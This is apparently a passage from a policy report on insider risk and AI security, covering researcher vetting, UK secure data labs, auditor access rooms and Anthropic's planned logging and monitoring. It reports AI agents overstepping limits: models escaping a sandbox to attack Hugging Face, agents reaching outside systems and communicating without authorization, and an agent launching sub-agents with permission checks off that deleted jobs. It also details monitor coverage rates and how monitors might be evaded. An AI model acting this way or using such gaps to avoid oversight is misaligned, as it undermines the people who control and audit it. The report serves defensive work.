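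The proposal's secrecy could also harm innocent people. To protect its sources, the government would withhold counterintelligence information from the company and give it only a recommendation. The company would probably follow it, since managers would not want to be responsible for ignoring a warning about a spy. An employee could then lose access to the most interesting work without learning why. A cleared reviewer independent of the investigators could hear an appeal without revealing the sources to the employee. Without an appeal like this, mistakes will be hard to find, and the company may keep losing good researchers because of them.

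### Relying on technical limits

A third approach is to build systems that do not depend on anyone's good character. If no employee can copy the weights alone, the company has less need to know which employees would want to. Such a limit works against American thieves as well as foreign ones, and against people who were honest when hired but have since come under pressure. It also protects employees with relatives abroad, because there is less point in threatening someone who can't deliver the weights.

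Experts who ranked security measures for AI seem to favor this approach. More than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society took part in interviews and a workshop for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Their top ten priorities include hardware that keeps model weights from being copied, confidential computing (which protects data and models in use), and detailed permissions for AI agents. Personnel vetting is not in the top ten.

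Among their wider priorities, Gekker and colleagues recommend personnel vetting "adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities" as part of cooperation between companies and governments, because developers face threats from foreign states that no single company can handle. They group vetting with the sharing of classified intelligence, which makes sense because a company needs that intelligence to recognize many foreign agents. The broader category of partnerships between government and industry on AI security ranked sixth in importance.

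Several of the people behind the ranking could profit from it. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security tests and audits to AI developers, and Lahav and Nevo own part of it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another coauthor, Everett Smith, cofounded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND told independent reviewers about these interests and had them check the paper for bias. The declared conflicts mainly affect the recommendations on audits, security testing and AI agents. Neither company's declared business includes background checks, so the recommendation on vetting is less suspect. Still, vetting may have missed the top ten partly because of who designed the exercise.

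Technical limits do little to protect ideas that engineers remember. They can help protect weights, but somebody has to install the protective hardware, approve changes to its software and repair it when it fails, and a spy in that job could disable the limits for everyone. Researchers also need permission to change a model's code in order to improve it, and a saboteur could misuse that permission.

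These gaps are a reason to combine technical limits with individual vetting. Vetting also becomes more practical when better design means fewer people need the strictest checks.

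## Secure research environments that admit outside researchers

Unlike an AI developer, which chooses its own employees, a public data laboratory has to admit researchers who work for someone else. British laboratories have admitted outside researchers for more than twenty years. They let thousands of them analyze school, court and health records, and combine fairly light vetting with strict limits on what anyone can take away.

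### The Secure Research Service

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, has run its Secure Research Service since 2004. The service holds detailed records about people and businesses. ONS decides who may use them, and how, with a framework called the Five Safes, which ONS defines in an older guide:

- Safe people: researchers have training and accreditation, and ONS trusts them to use data appropriately.
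- Safe projects: the research is valuable and ethical, and the public benefits from it.
- Safe settings: researchers can reach the data only through ONS's secure systems.
- Safe outputs: staff check all results to make sure they can't identify anyone.
- Safe data: the records contain no names, addresses or other direct identifiers.

Suppose an economist wants to study whether help at school affects later earnings. She first needs accreditation, for which ONS requires a degree with a substantial amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research. She takes a free course on data security and passes a test, ONS verifies her qualifications, and she accepts a declaration that commits her to confidentiality. Her name goes on a public register unless she gives a reason to leave it out. Accreditation lasts five years, after which she has to pass the test again. A junior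 colleague can get provisional accreditation for three years if a fully accredited researcher at the same organization takes responsibility for any breaches he commits.

This vetting mostly tests competence. It should exclude people who don't understand the rules, but a spy with a statistics degree could pass. Unlike AI developers' background checks on employees, it doesn't cover debts or foreign ties. ONS planned to add an identity check only when it replaced its accreditation system in 2025, according to ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics to replace the Research Accreditation Service in April*. Accreditation takes around three to five weeks, according to Research Data Scotland's *Accredited researcher status introduced for research access service applications*.

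Even after accreditation, the economist has to apply for particular datasets and explain how the public will benefit. An independent panel reviews the application, or its secretariat does if the project is simple and low-risk. ONS then creates a project space that contains only the datasets she asked for, following the principle of least privilege. ADR UK's *Office for National Statistics (ONS)* (2025) reports over 6,000 accredited researchers, of whom about 1,900 are working on some 800 live projects at any time. So about two-thirds of accredited researchers have no current project through which to access data. The panel approved more than 1,300 projects in its first five years, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel five years delivering research* (2025). These figures measure use of the service and don't include how many researchers broke its rules.

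The economist's most sensitive dataset determines where she can work. ONS's *Accessing the Secure Research Service* describes three levels of access. At the strictest, she has to book either a terminal at an ONS office in Hampshire or South Wales, open on weekdays from nine to four, or a SafePod, a small secure room at a university. At the loosest, she can work from home on her employer's computer, but only at her registered address. She can use her phone only to receive a login code, and ONS monitors all access continuously.

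Nobody may log in from outside the UK. Unlike the June export order, this rule depends on where people are, not on their citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a British university can apply for accreditation. A British professor can't log in during a trip to Spain. ONS loses some foreign collaborators because of the rule, but British courts can more easily act against people who are in the country.

### Checking results and punishing breaches

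The economist can't copy her results out of the service. She submits each file to ONS staff, who check whether it could reveal anything about an individual. Counts in a table should generally be at least ten, because a table showing two high earners in a village might let neighbors identify them.

Even when every table meets the threshold, two tables together can reveal information about one person. Suppose a researcher's first table shows that 14 pupils in a town received psychiatric care, and a second shows 13 for the same town without one small school. Both counts meet the threshold, but subtracting one from the other reveals that exactly one pupil at that school received care. Staff therefore have to compare each new file with what they have already released, which takes time. During the pandemic ONS warned researchers to expect up to five working days, and in 2024 it simplified the process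 to speed it up, as ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024) reports.

Output checks can't stop a researcher from remembering a figure she saw on the screen or giving her login to a friend, so secure laboratories rely on penalties to deter this. The UK Data Service runs one such laboratory, SecureLab, and offers some data from the Office for National Statistics. Under the service's *Licence compliance policy* (2026), a user who passes on login details faces temporary or permanent suspension and possibly legal action.

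The policy lists that penalty for less sensitive data. In SecureLab, sharing a login would presumably count as infringing the security requirements, for which the user's whole institution loses access for a year. The user can also lose funding from the Economic and Social Research Council for up to five years, and the institution for one. A user who shares the sensitive data itself is banned permanently, and the institution is banned for five years. Disclosing personal information can also be a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison.

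Punishing the institution gives a university a strong reason to supervise its researchers, but it also encourages colleagues to keep quiet about a breach. The policy tries to counter this by making failure to report a separate offense and allowing lighter penalties for people who report their own accidents. Users can appeal to the service's director, who can remove the penalty or increase it. The penalties probably deter some supervisors from lending their logins to students during the weeks the students wait for accreditation.

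### OpenSAFELY

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English family doctors' patient records, doesn't let researchers see individual records. Researchers and software developers at the University of Oxford built it with many collaborators. An analyst writes her code on her own computer, tests it on randomly generated dummy data, and publishes it on GitHub. She then submits the code as a job, which the platform runs on the real records inside a secure environment. She sees summary tables and graphs through a tool called Airlock, and nothing leaves the environment until it has been checked to make sure it can't identify a patient.

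The Bennett Institute (2025), the Oxford group behind OpenSAFELY, explains that the platform automatically records what each job does, who requested it and when, and displays this on a public dashboard. This log is easier to use than Google's, in which an entry showed little about why someone had moved a file, because an OpenSAFELY entry leads to the complete program and a description of the project. A patient or a rival researcher can compare the two and complain if the program does something the description doesn't mention.

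OpenSAFELY therefore needs to know less about its users. ONS has to trust the economist not to look for her neighbor in the records on her screen, and UK Biobank, a large health database, had to trust researchers with copies on their own computers. An OpenSAFELY analyst can't browse individual records and has no copy to sell, so it matters much less whether she is in debt or whether a foreign government could threaten her parents.

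Some vetting is still necessary. According to Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, OpenSAFELY checks, as far as possible, that new users are trustworthy, and researchers must pass a course before they can view results. A dishonest analyst could write code that counts the patients with one politician's birth year, town and rare disease. The output check should block the result, and the published code would be evidence against the analyst. Some of the platform's developers can access the underlying tables, in which codes replace patients' identities. These developers need closer vetting than users do, but there are far fewer of them.

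The drawback is that analysts can't look at the data when something goes wrong. Real records contain mistakes that dummy data may lack, such as a height in inches in a column of centimeters, so code can work in testing and then produce nonsense on the real data. The analyst has to find the cause from log files and summaries. Even so, the Bennett Institute's *OpenSAFELY in brief* (2025) counts over a hundred completed outputs from the platform.

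### UK Biobank's data on sale

UK Biobank holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on about 500,000 volunteers. Until late 2024, it let approved researchers download data to their own systems. On 20 April 2026 it told the British government that it had found its data in three listings on Chinese e-commerce sites, and that at least one seemed to cover every volunteer, as Arab 48's *بيانات صحية لـ 500 ألف شخص عُرضت للبيع عبر "علي بابا"* (2026) reports. Alibaba and the British and Chinese governments had the listings removed, and there is no evidence that anyone bought the data.

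Three research institutions in China had lawfully downloaded the UK Biobank data that was listed for sale, according to European Pravda's *У Британії заявили про витік медичних даних британців на китайські торговельні платформи* (2026). The technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament it was "a legitimate download by a legitimately accredited organisation", as quoted in Financial Express' *Medical data of half a million British volunteers put up for sale*. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, called the listings a clear breach of contract. The files had no names or addresses, but they included volunteers' sex, month and year of birth, and details of their lives. Someone who already knew a few facts about a volunteer might be able to find that person's record.

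Approving researchers couldn't have prevented this by itself. According to the minister, the organizations were what they claimed to be and had permission to download the data. After the download, UK Biobank could control their use of the data only through a contract. It identified the three institutions and revoked their access, but revoking access doesn't delete any copies. At ONS, the same researchers would have had to get half a million records past staff who check outputs closely enough to question a count of nine.

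A data holder can make leaks easier to trace by giving the same people different ID numbers in each project, so that the numbers in a stolen file match only one project. However, the data is already public by the time a leak is traced.

UK Biobank closed its research platform for work that it said might take three weeks. It planned to limit the size of files researchers could export, but didn't expect full automated checks until late 2026, according to The Whistler's *UK Biobank Breach Exposes 500,000 Records On Alibaba*. A size limit makes bulk copying harder but still allows the export of a small file about a few hundred people. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in phases, with full checks on the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their institutions. The data management check is the most relevant,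 because nobody has suggested that the institutions lied about who they were.

The case will also strengthen calls to exclude Chinese researchers. The Whistler cites an earlier report that one in five successful applications to UK Biobank came from China, so exclusion would have stopped these three institutions but also prevented a large share of the research. Keeping the data on the platform would have stopped them without excluding anyone.

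### One login to Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, serves researchers from many institutions. Its operators can't know every user personally, so they rely on each user's home institution to confirm who the user is, an arrangement called federated login. The operators decide separately what each user may do.

Consider a doctoral student who joins a project on the machine. The project comes first, because she registers her identity only as part of getting permission to join. Once she is a member, she types the command "clifton auth" on her laptop. As Isambard's user guide explains, this opens her browser at the facility's portal. A European service called MyAccessID sends her on to her own university's login page, where she enters her password, so Isambard never receives it. She also has to provide a second factor, such as a code from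 her phone. (People whose institutions don't take part in MyAccessID use a separate "identity provider of last resort".)

The portal has now confirmed who she is, but not whether she may use the supercomputer. A system called Waldur holds the list of projects, members and roles. If she is on the list, Isambard signs a short-lived certificate for her laptop. The certificate states that the public key matching the secret key already on her laptop belongs to her until a set time. When she connects, the supercomputer checks the signature and expiry time, and the laptop proves that it holds the secret key without revealing it.

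Suppose the certificate lasts twelve hours and she gets one at nine in the morning. At noon the head of her project removes her from the list. She can still open new connections until nine that evening, but then she needs a new certificate, which she can't get because Waldur no longer lists her. She also can't get one if her university closes her account, so nobody has to search the supercomputer for old passwords. But a connection that is already open can outlast the certificate, because the SSH software that most supercomputers use checks the time only when a connection starts. To remove her immediately, the operators would also have to end her sessions and cancel her jobs.

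The design also limits the damage from a stolen login. It follows an approach called zero trust, in which no part of the system accepts a request merely because it comes from inside the network. The designers put the login computers and the management systems in separate zones, and administrators prove their identity through a separate service. A thief with the student's certificate could therefore reach her project's files but shouldn't be able to reconfigure the machine.

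The researcher could still give a friend copies of her key and certificate, which would work until they expired. After that, the friend would need her password and second factor. Her university has confirmed only that she has an account there, not that she is honest. A university that is slow to close accounts also weakens the supercomputer's security.

An AI developer could use the same design for outside testers. The testing firm would verify its staff's identities, and the developer would keep its own list of who could use each model. A tester who left the firm would lose access within hours, which addresses the risk listed as access persistence in RUSI's matrix.

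### Secure rooms for auditors of AI models

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, propose giving people who audit AI models something like ONS's secure rooms. They begin with two leaks. In January 2024, a model from the French developer Mistral leaked, apparently through an employee of a company Mistral had shared it with. Meta planned to release LLaMA gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the forum 4chan a week after its announcement. Auditors who receive a model's weights could leak them in the same way, though neither of these leaks came from an audit.

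A developer could avoid this by only letting auditors send questions to a model over the internet, but Volkov and colleagues think such audits are too shallow. An auditor who sees only answers has to guess which questions might reveal a problem. An auditor with access to the weights can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes when the input or the weights change slightly, and use them to search systematically for inputs that make the model misbehave.

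One proposal is a guarded, soundproof room where auditors hand over their phones and then get full access to the model. A cheaper option is a laptop that has a minimal operating system and no working ports, and can connect only to the developer's computers. The developer can watch for unusual activity and lock the laptop remotely.

Both ideas protect weights well because a model has so many. The leaked Mistral model had about 70 billion, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If an auditor displayed them as text and photographed 2,500 bytes every second, she would need about 650 days of continuous work. She could go faster by writing a program that displayed the weights as patterns of black and white squares and filming the screen. With 32,400 squares and ten patterns a second, the theft would take 40 days, which is still slow enough for monitoring to catch. But the laptop clearly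 offers weaker protection than the room, where she has no camera.

The effect on auditors' productivity is harder to estimate. In what they describe as an opinion piece, Volkov and colleagues ask whether productivity would fall by 20 percent or by a factor of ten, and leave the question to later work. The 1,900 active researchers at ONS show that many statisticians accept such conditions, but AI auditors might find them harder. Under ONS's older guide, researchers couldn't bring in packages from GitHub or CRAN, a library of free statistical software. Statisticians can often manage with standard programs, but an auditor who examines the inside of a new model may depend on a newly released tool.

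The larger difficulty is that a model produces new information when someone asks it a question. Suppose Marek Dolan, the invented tester from an outside firm, uses a secure room to find out whether a helpful-only model can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. If it can, he will have read the explanation. The room keeps him from taking the 140 gigabytes of weights, but he may well leave remembering the two steps that an attacker was missing.

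Two of the Five Safes, safe data and safe outputs, are hard to apply to audits of AI models. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) can remove names from its data and still leave it useful to economists. But if a developer removes a model's dangerous knowledge of viruses before an audit, the auditor can't test for it. The auditor can sometimes use a harmless substitute, such as questions about a virus that doesn't infect humans, but then has to argue that the result applies to dangerous viruses. Outputs are also harder to check. ONS staff can start with a simple rule about counts below ten, but someone checking the auditor's notes has to know enough virology to recognize a dangerous sentence, so the checker needs vetting too.

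The room also has to contain the model. Unlike a dataset, a model can escape, as the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face did from a sandbox during a test. Even if Dolan is completely honest, a model he tests might find a way out through his terminal's connection. Locked doors and confiscated phones don't affect this risk, so the developer needs to limit what the model's own computers can connect to, as it would for any test of hacking ability.

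Some audits could follow OpenSAFELY instead. Dolan would write his test using a small public model in place of dummy data, and the developer would run it on its own model and return only the scores. He would never see a dangerous answer, so the developer would need to know much less about him. This works for tests with fixed questions and automatic scoring, but it doesn't suit exploratory work, where each question depends on the last answer. OpenSAFELY also requires researchers to publish their code in advance, which Dolan couldn't do because the developer could train the model to pass his test.

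Even if Dolan works in a secure room, the developer could learn his questions from its logs before he finishes. Unlike most economists at ONS, an auditor is studying the organization that controls his access. A developer that dislikes his findings could suspend him for a minor breach or refuse to admit him again. The independent panel is therefore one of the parts of the British system most useful for AI audits. A similar panel could accredit auditors, hear their appeals, and keep the detailed logs sealed until the audit ends, unless an automatic alarm requires someone to read them sooner.

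## Anthropic's plan to record all essential AI development work

Anthropic plans to record all work that is critical to building its models, whether done by its staff or by the AI systems that work alongside them. It calls this goal an "eyes on everything" state and aims to reach it by 1 January 2027.

### The promise and its deadline

The plan dates from February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company will collect logs of all critical AI development activities in one place. It will use AI to search them for security threats, training that departs from the published principles for its models, and "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)".

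The date is based on a forecast in the Frontier Safety Roadmap that accompanies the policy. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. Employees would then have less first-hand knowledge of how their company trained its latest model and would depend more on records.

Anthropic can miss this goal without breaking a promise, because the policy describes roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" but public goals on which the company will openly grade itself. The policy's stated aim is to "achieve" an eyes-on-everything state, while the roadmap's heading is "Moving toward" one, which would let the company claim success with gaps remaining.

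The goal has no public grade yet. By 19 October, Anthropic had posted twelve updates to the roadmap, and none reported progress on central records. The goal's wording and date had not changed since the May version.

But Anthropic has finished one project that should help, which puts a cryptographic signature on all text its models produce internally. If anyone alters the text, the signature no longer matches. So far this has caught one harmless glitch. A prototype also checks that an output came from a particular set of weights, so investigators could confirm that the model named in a log entry wrote the text.

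Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists projects that the company was considering in February for a program of ambitious security research. They included a pilot of continuous vetting for staff in high-risk roles, and software that would learn what normal activity looks like and flag departures from it. Anthropic chose two other projects for the program, although it may be working on these ideas elsewhere.

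### What Anthropic monitors now

Anthropic was not starting from nothing. The contents list of Anthropic's February Risk Report includes automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and monitoring of proposed code changes. The second Risk Report, from August, gives coverage figures. A security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), sets out how much internal traffic AI monitors read after the fact:

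| Internal traffic | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | All, but without the prompts |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5%, without the prompts |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If an agent misbehaves over ten requests, a monitor that reads a random 25 percent of requests has about a 94 percent chance of reading at least one of the ten, compared with about 2 percent for a monitor that reads 0.2 percent. In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer acted against outside computer systems without permission during testing. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all occurred in traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2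 percent.

Logging can also stop without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological weapons questions were off on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models' answers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges on the platforms during that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. The setting did not affect the transcripts, so Anthropic could still search them, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

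The Next Web also reports that a few contractors exploited a flaw on the same platforms to obtain an API key, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. This looks like the incident that Bloomberg revealed in April. If so, the August report adds that the contractors got in with a stolen key and that Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, neither of which Anthropic disclosed at the time. But Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, as Google did with Linwei Ding.

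### What a useful entry contains

No company can usefully record everything that happens on its computers, so it has to choose what to log based on what it wants to protect. For a development environment, that means logging who reads or copies model weights, who starts a training job and with what code and data, and who changes a safety test. The log should also include questions to unreleased models and their answers, files leaving the network, changes to anyone's permissions, and above all changes to the logging itself. It should include refused access requests too, because a person who gets forty refusals in a week may be trying to get around the restrictions.

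Suppose Joan Petrie, the invented researcher, has an AI agent correct one of her safety tests. The log might contain this entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 17 November 2026, 14:32:08 UTC |
| Sequence number | 88,214,306 |
| Account | agent-petrie-0731 |
| Responsible person | Joan Petrie, logged in at 14:05 with her hardware key |
| Machine | eval-cluster-12 |
| Action | Changed a file |
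| Object | Virus protocol test, version 41 to version 42 |
| Purpose | Request 2218: correct a scoring error |
| Approval | Samuel Osei, 14:29:00 UTC |
| Result | Allowed |
| Fingerprint of previous entry | 51ab07d4 |

A year later, a colleague discovers that the test misses a dangerous ability. An investigator can retrieve versions 41 and 42 and see what changed. If the request was to correct a scoring error but version 42 lacks thirty of the old questions, Petrie and Osei both need to explain why the questions are missing. If the entry had recorded only an account name and "changed a file", the investigator would know that an edit took place but would have to guess the rest.

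The timestamps put the approval three minutes before the change, but that order is reliable only if the clocks on the approval system and the cluster match. A computer's quartz clock might run fast by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After four months without correction, it would be almost three and a half minutes ahead. If the approval system had that clock, Osei's approval would appear to come after the edit, and an honest reviewer would look as though he had covered up for a colleague.

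Companies avoid this by having every machine regularly check its clock against a common reference, which normally keeps the differences to a small fraction of a second. They also record times in UTC to avoid confusion between offices in different time zones. The sequence number also helps, because it gives the order of entries in one log even if the clock jumps, and a missing number reveals a missing entry.

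### Storage that administrators cannot alter

An administrator who can edit the log can hide their own theft. The usual defense is to send each machine's log entries immediately to a separate system, run by different people, that prevents entries from being changed or deleted before a set date. An intruder who takes over the original machine can falsify new entries but not those already sent.

The last field in Petrie's entry helps detect tampering. A program calculates a short number, called a fingerprint, from each entry's contents, which include the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. To hide the change, they have to recalculate 501, which breaks the match with 502, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with complete control of the system could do this, so every hour the company gives the latest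 fingerprint to an outside party, perhaps an auditor. The auditor learns nothing about the log's contents, but can later show that somebody has changed earlier entries.

None of this helps when a machine never sends a record. Anthropic therefore needs an alarm that goes off when a busy machine or a filter stops producing records. Such an alarm might have ended the gap on its contractor platforms well before eleven months had passed, because a total absence of flags across so many exchanges is suspicious.

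How long a developer should keep the records depends on how long it takes to catch insiders. Google found Ding's first uploads nineteen months after he made them. If Google had kept records for only one year, it would have lost those from his first seven months. A developer could reasonably keep the basic facts (account, time, object, result) for five years or more. The full text of questions and answers is a harder case because some of it may be dangerous or personal, and a few months might be enough.

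Anthropic has accepted a similar argument for its customers' data. ai.rud.is reports that the company is moving toward keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An employee trying to steal a training recipe would be willing to wait far longer than 30 days.

### Who reads the logs

At Anthropic, AI monitors scan the traffic first, and a second stage filters out false positives. Researchers then manually review about 50 trajectories a week (a trajectory is the record of one agent's steps). If each review takes an hour, that is more than a full-time job for one person.

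Records about employees need different reviewers, such as a small team that reports to neither the employees' managers nor the system administrators. Its members could see "employee 3187" instead of a name until a second person agrees that the case justifies revealing it. The system should also log the team's searches, because security analysts are insiders too and could misuse their access, for example by looking up an ex-partner.

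Someone also has to act on what the readers find. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office cites OpenAI's report on its agents, according to which one OpenAI team noticed the models' unauthorized communication as early as late May but did not escalate it. The office asks whether anyone at Anthropic or the security firm Irregular had seen unusual traffic in their own tests before 23 July.

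AI can search far more records than a team of people could, but it can look in the wrong place. When Anthropic first searched its old test transcripts for incidents, it wanted to disclose them quickly and relied on an AI agent. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered them in August, while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, first scanning all of them for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses.

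It is probably right to run a simple test on every record first, then a more sophisticated one on the records it flags. This leaves fewer gaps than using the sophisticated test to select which records to examine.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, more bluntly criticizes Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably reveal seriously misbehaving models. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during tests, and the company did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The records existed, so a central archive alone would not have solved the problem. Anthropic also needs to search its records continuously, including for problems it does not yet have a reason to suspect.

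Anthropic's monitors are also versions of Claude, so they may share weaknesses with the models they monitor. Someone who knows how the monitoring works could try to avoid it. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

### Fifty false alarms

Suppose a developer has 5,000 staff and five of them are malicious. Software searches the logs, catches 90 percent of the malicious staff and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent. That sounds like an excellent detector. It produces 4.5 true alarms on average and about 50 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

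4.5 / (4.5 + 50) ≈ 8%

Background checks have the same imbalance, but a company runs them once every few years and monitors logs continuously. If the software reassesses everyone each month and wrongly flags different people each time, it will raise about 600 false alarms a year, while the number of thieves stays at five.

Raising the software's alarm threshold makes its alarms more reliable, but it misses more malicious staff. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent but catches only 60 percent of the malicious staff. The software now raises three true alarms and five false ones, so 37.5 percent of its alarms are correct. It misses two of the five malicious staff members, whereas with the lower threshold it would typically miss at most one.

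A second, independent sign works better. Suppose the company flags people who download an unusual amount, then checks whether each of them was also reading files unrelated to their project. If this second test catches 90 percent of thieves and flags 10 percent of innocent people, about four true alarms and five false ones remain, so roughly 45 percent are correct. The calculation fails if the two signs have a common innocent cause. For example, an engineer who has just changed teams may download a lot and read files unrelated to the project still listed under her name.

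If the company monitors only a small group, such as the people who can move model weights, it has fewer alarms to investigate. But each alarm is more likely to be correct only if thieves are more common in that group.

A company can plant a fake document, such as a training recipe for a model that doesn't exist, in a folder that nobody has a reason to visit. Copying it is a strong sign of snooping, because almost the only innocent explanation is that the person opened the wrong folder by mistake.

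The 90 percent detection rate in this example is also much harder to measure than the 1 percent false alarm rate, because a company can count false alarms but doesn't know how many thieves it missed. It can estimate the detection rate by staging thefts, but if the software catches 18 out of 20, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. Real thieves may also behave differently from employees pretending to be thieves.

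An alarm that is right 8 percent of the time can still be worth having, depending on how the company responds. If each alarm starts a quiet two-day review of one account, the company finds four or five thieves in about 109 working days, which is little work for that result. But suspending every flagged account immediately would take access away from 50 innocent people.

### Logins for AI agents

All of this assumes that an account in the log identifies the person who chose to take the logged action. That assumption fails when AI agents work under an employee's login.

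Suppose Petrie asks an agent to clear out her old test results and goes home. Overnight, it deletes a data set that four other teams use. If the agent has her login, the log shows that Petrie deleted the data, though neither she nor anyone else chose to. An employee who deletes the data deliberately could also blame the agent, and no one could disprove it from the log.

According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose AI use the company wasn't recording gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Newer controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping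 the checks, but Anthropic's monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

The remedy is to give each agent its own identity, tied to the person responsible for it. When Petrie sets the task, she proves who she is with her hardware key. The company's login system then issues a credential that identifies the agent as agent-petrie-0731, acting for Joan Petrie, and allows it to delete files in her results folder until eight o'clock. Every system the agent contacts checks the credential and logs both names. An attempt to delete the shared data set at three in the morning would fail, both because the data set is outside her folder and because the credential would have expired.

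The agent should never have a permission that Petrie lacks, or she could use it to open files that are closed to her. It should also have fewer permissions than she does, because it needs access for only one task, not her whole job. If the agent starts other agents, each should get a still narrower credential that lists Petrie and every agent above it in the chain. If Anthropic's agents had held credentials for only their own jobs, the mistaken deletion would probably have failed.

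An agent with short-lived credentials has to renew them many times during a three-day task. If Petrie must approve each renewal, she will soon approve them without reading. A sensible rule would be to renew routine permissions automatically while her original request remains open, and to ask her only when the agent requests a new permission.

Giving an agent a separate identity doesn't make it trustworthy, because it may still follow hidden instructions in a web page it reads, using permissions it properly holds. The damage is limited to what those permissions allow, and the log at least separates Petrie's instruction from the agent's later actions, though it doesn't settle who is to blame. Petrie's manager might reasonably hold her responsible for a careless instruction, but not for a deletion that no careful person would have expected.

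The US government is still at an early stage in this area. Booth and colleagues published their NIST draft on agent identity on 5 February 2026. They ask companies and agencies how to identify and control agents that can enter business systems and act with limited supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the intended result is a demonstration in NIST's laboratories using commercially available products, and a practical guide based on it.

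*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference talk by a co-author of the draft, reports over 600 formal responses. But the talk, scheduled for 10 November, was still about feedback and next steps, so developers using agents today have to design their own arrangements. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents as the third most important AI security priority, ahead of hardware to protect model weights.

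### Privacy and dissent

European law limits this kind of monitoring. Data protection rules in the EU and Britain require an employer to tell staff what it records, to have a lawful reason, and to collect only the data it needs for that reason. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favor of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account, partly because Romania's courts had not checked whether the company had warned him in advance. In Germany, a company with a works council (an elected staff body) needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees. The EU's AI Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk, which will bring duties such as human oversight.

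American employers have more freedom to monitor activity on their own systems, but New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California gives employees of larger companies the right to know what data the company holds about them.

Under these laws, a company can easily justify recording who copied model weights or changed a safety test, because the record concerns the company's own property and the potential harm is large. Anthropic's goal fits this kind of record, since it covers "critical AI development activities". A company would struggle to justify having AI read every private chat between colleagues, so it could leave chats out of the routine search and open them only in a specific investigation, with a second person's approval.

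Monitoring chats would also harm honest criticism more than monitoring other activity would. "Concerning behavior" can be interpreted broadly. An engineer might ask an internal model to help her write a memo against releasing a product. If the search flags the memo and her manager hears about it, her colleagues will keep their doubts to themselves, and the company will lose warnings it needs. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model told to look for disloyalty could easily misclassify anger about a safety decision as a motive to steal.

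The best reply is to define the triggers as acts rather than opinions, such as copying weights, interfering with another person's training job, or switching off a log. A company can show staff the instructions it gives the search model and keep a record of every change to them. Anthropic shares the unredacted roadmap with all full-time employees, so they can judge its plans better than the public. Still, whoever controls the search could quietly add a question about a critic. If a company's leaders can do that without an outsider finding out, staff have good reason to be careful about what they write.

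### Whistleblowers

An employee collecting evidence that her company has broken its safety rules looks very much like a thief, because she opens documents outside her project, saves copies and contacts somebody outside the company. A good detector will flag her, and the alert will identify her by name because each account belongs to one person.

Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations of the policy anonymously and choose among several recipients, and it promises to protect them from retaliation. If the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy, a board member must be among the recipients. But a report is not anonymous if the logs show who opened the form. The reporting channel must therefore be separate from the monitored systems, perhaps at an outside law firm that staff can call from their own phones. A company could also forbid its security team to search the logs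 for the source of a protected report, and have an outside auditor check that the team complies.

California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, also includes whistleblower protections. Anthropic earlier proposed making it illegal for a developer to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. Because existing laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, this would protect an employee who exposes such a lie. Both measures give her a remedy after retaliation, though it may take years to win, and neither keeps a manager from learning her name.

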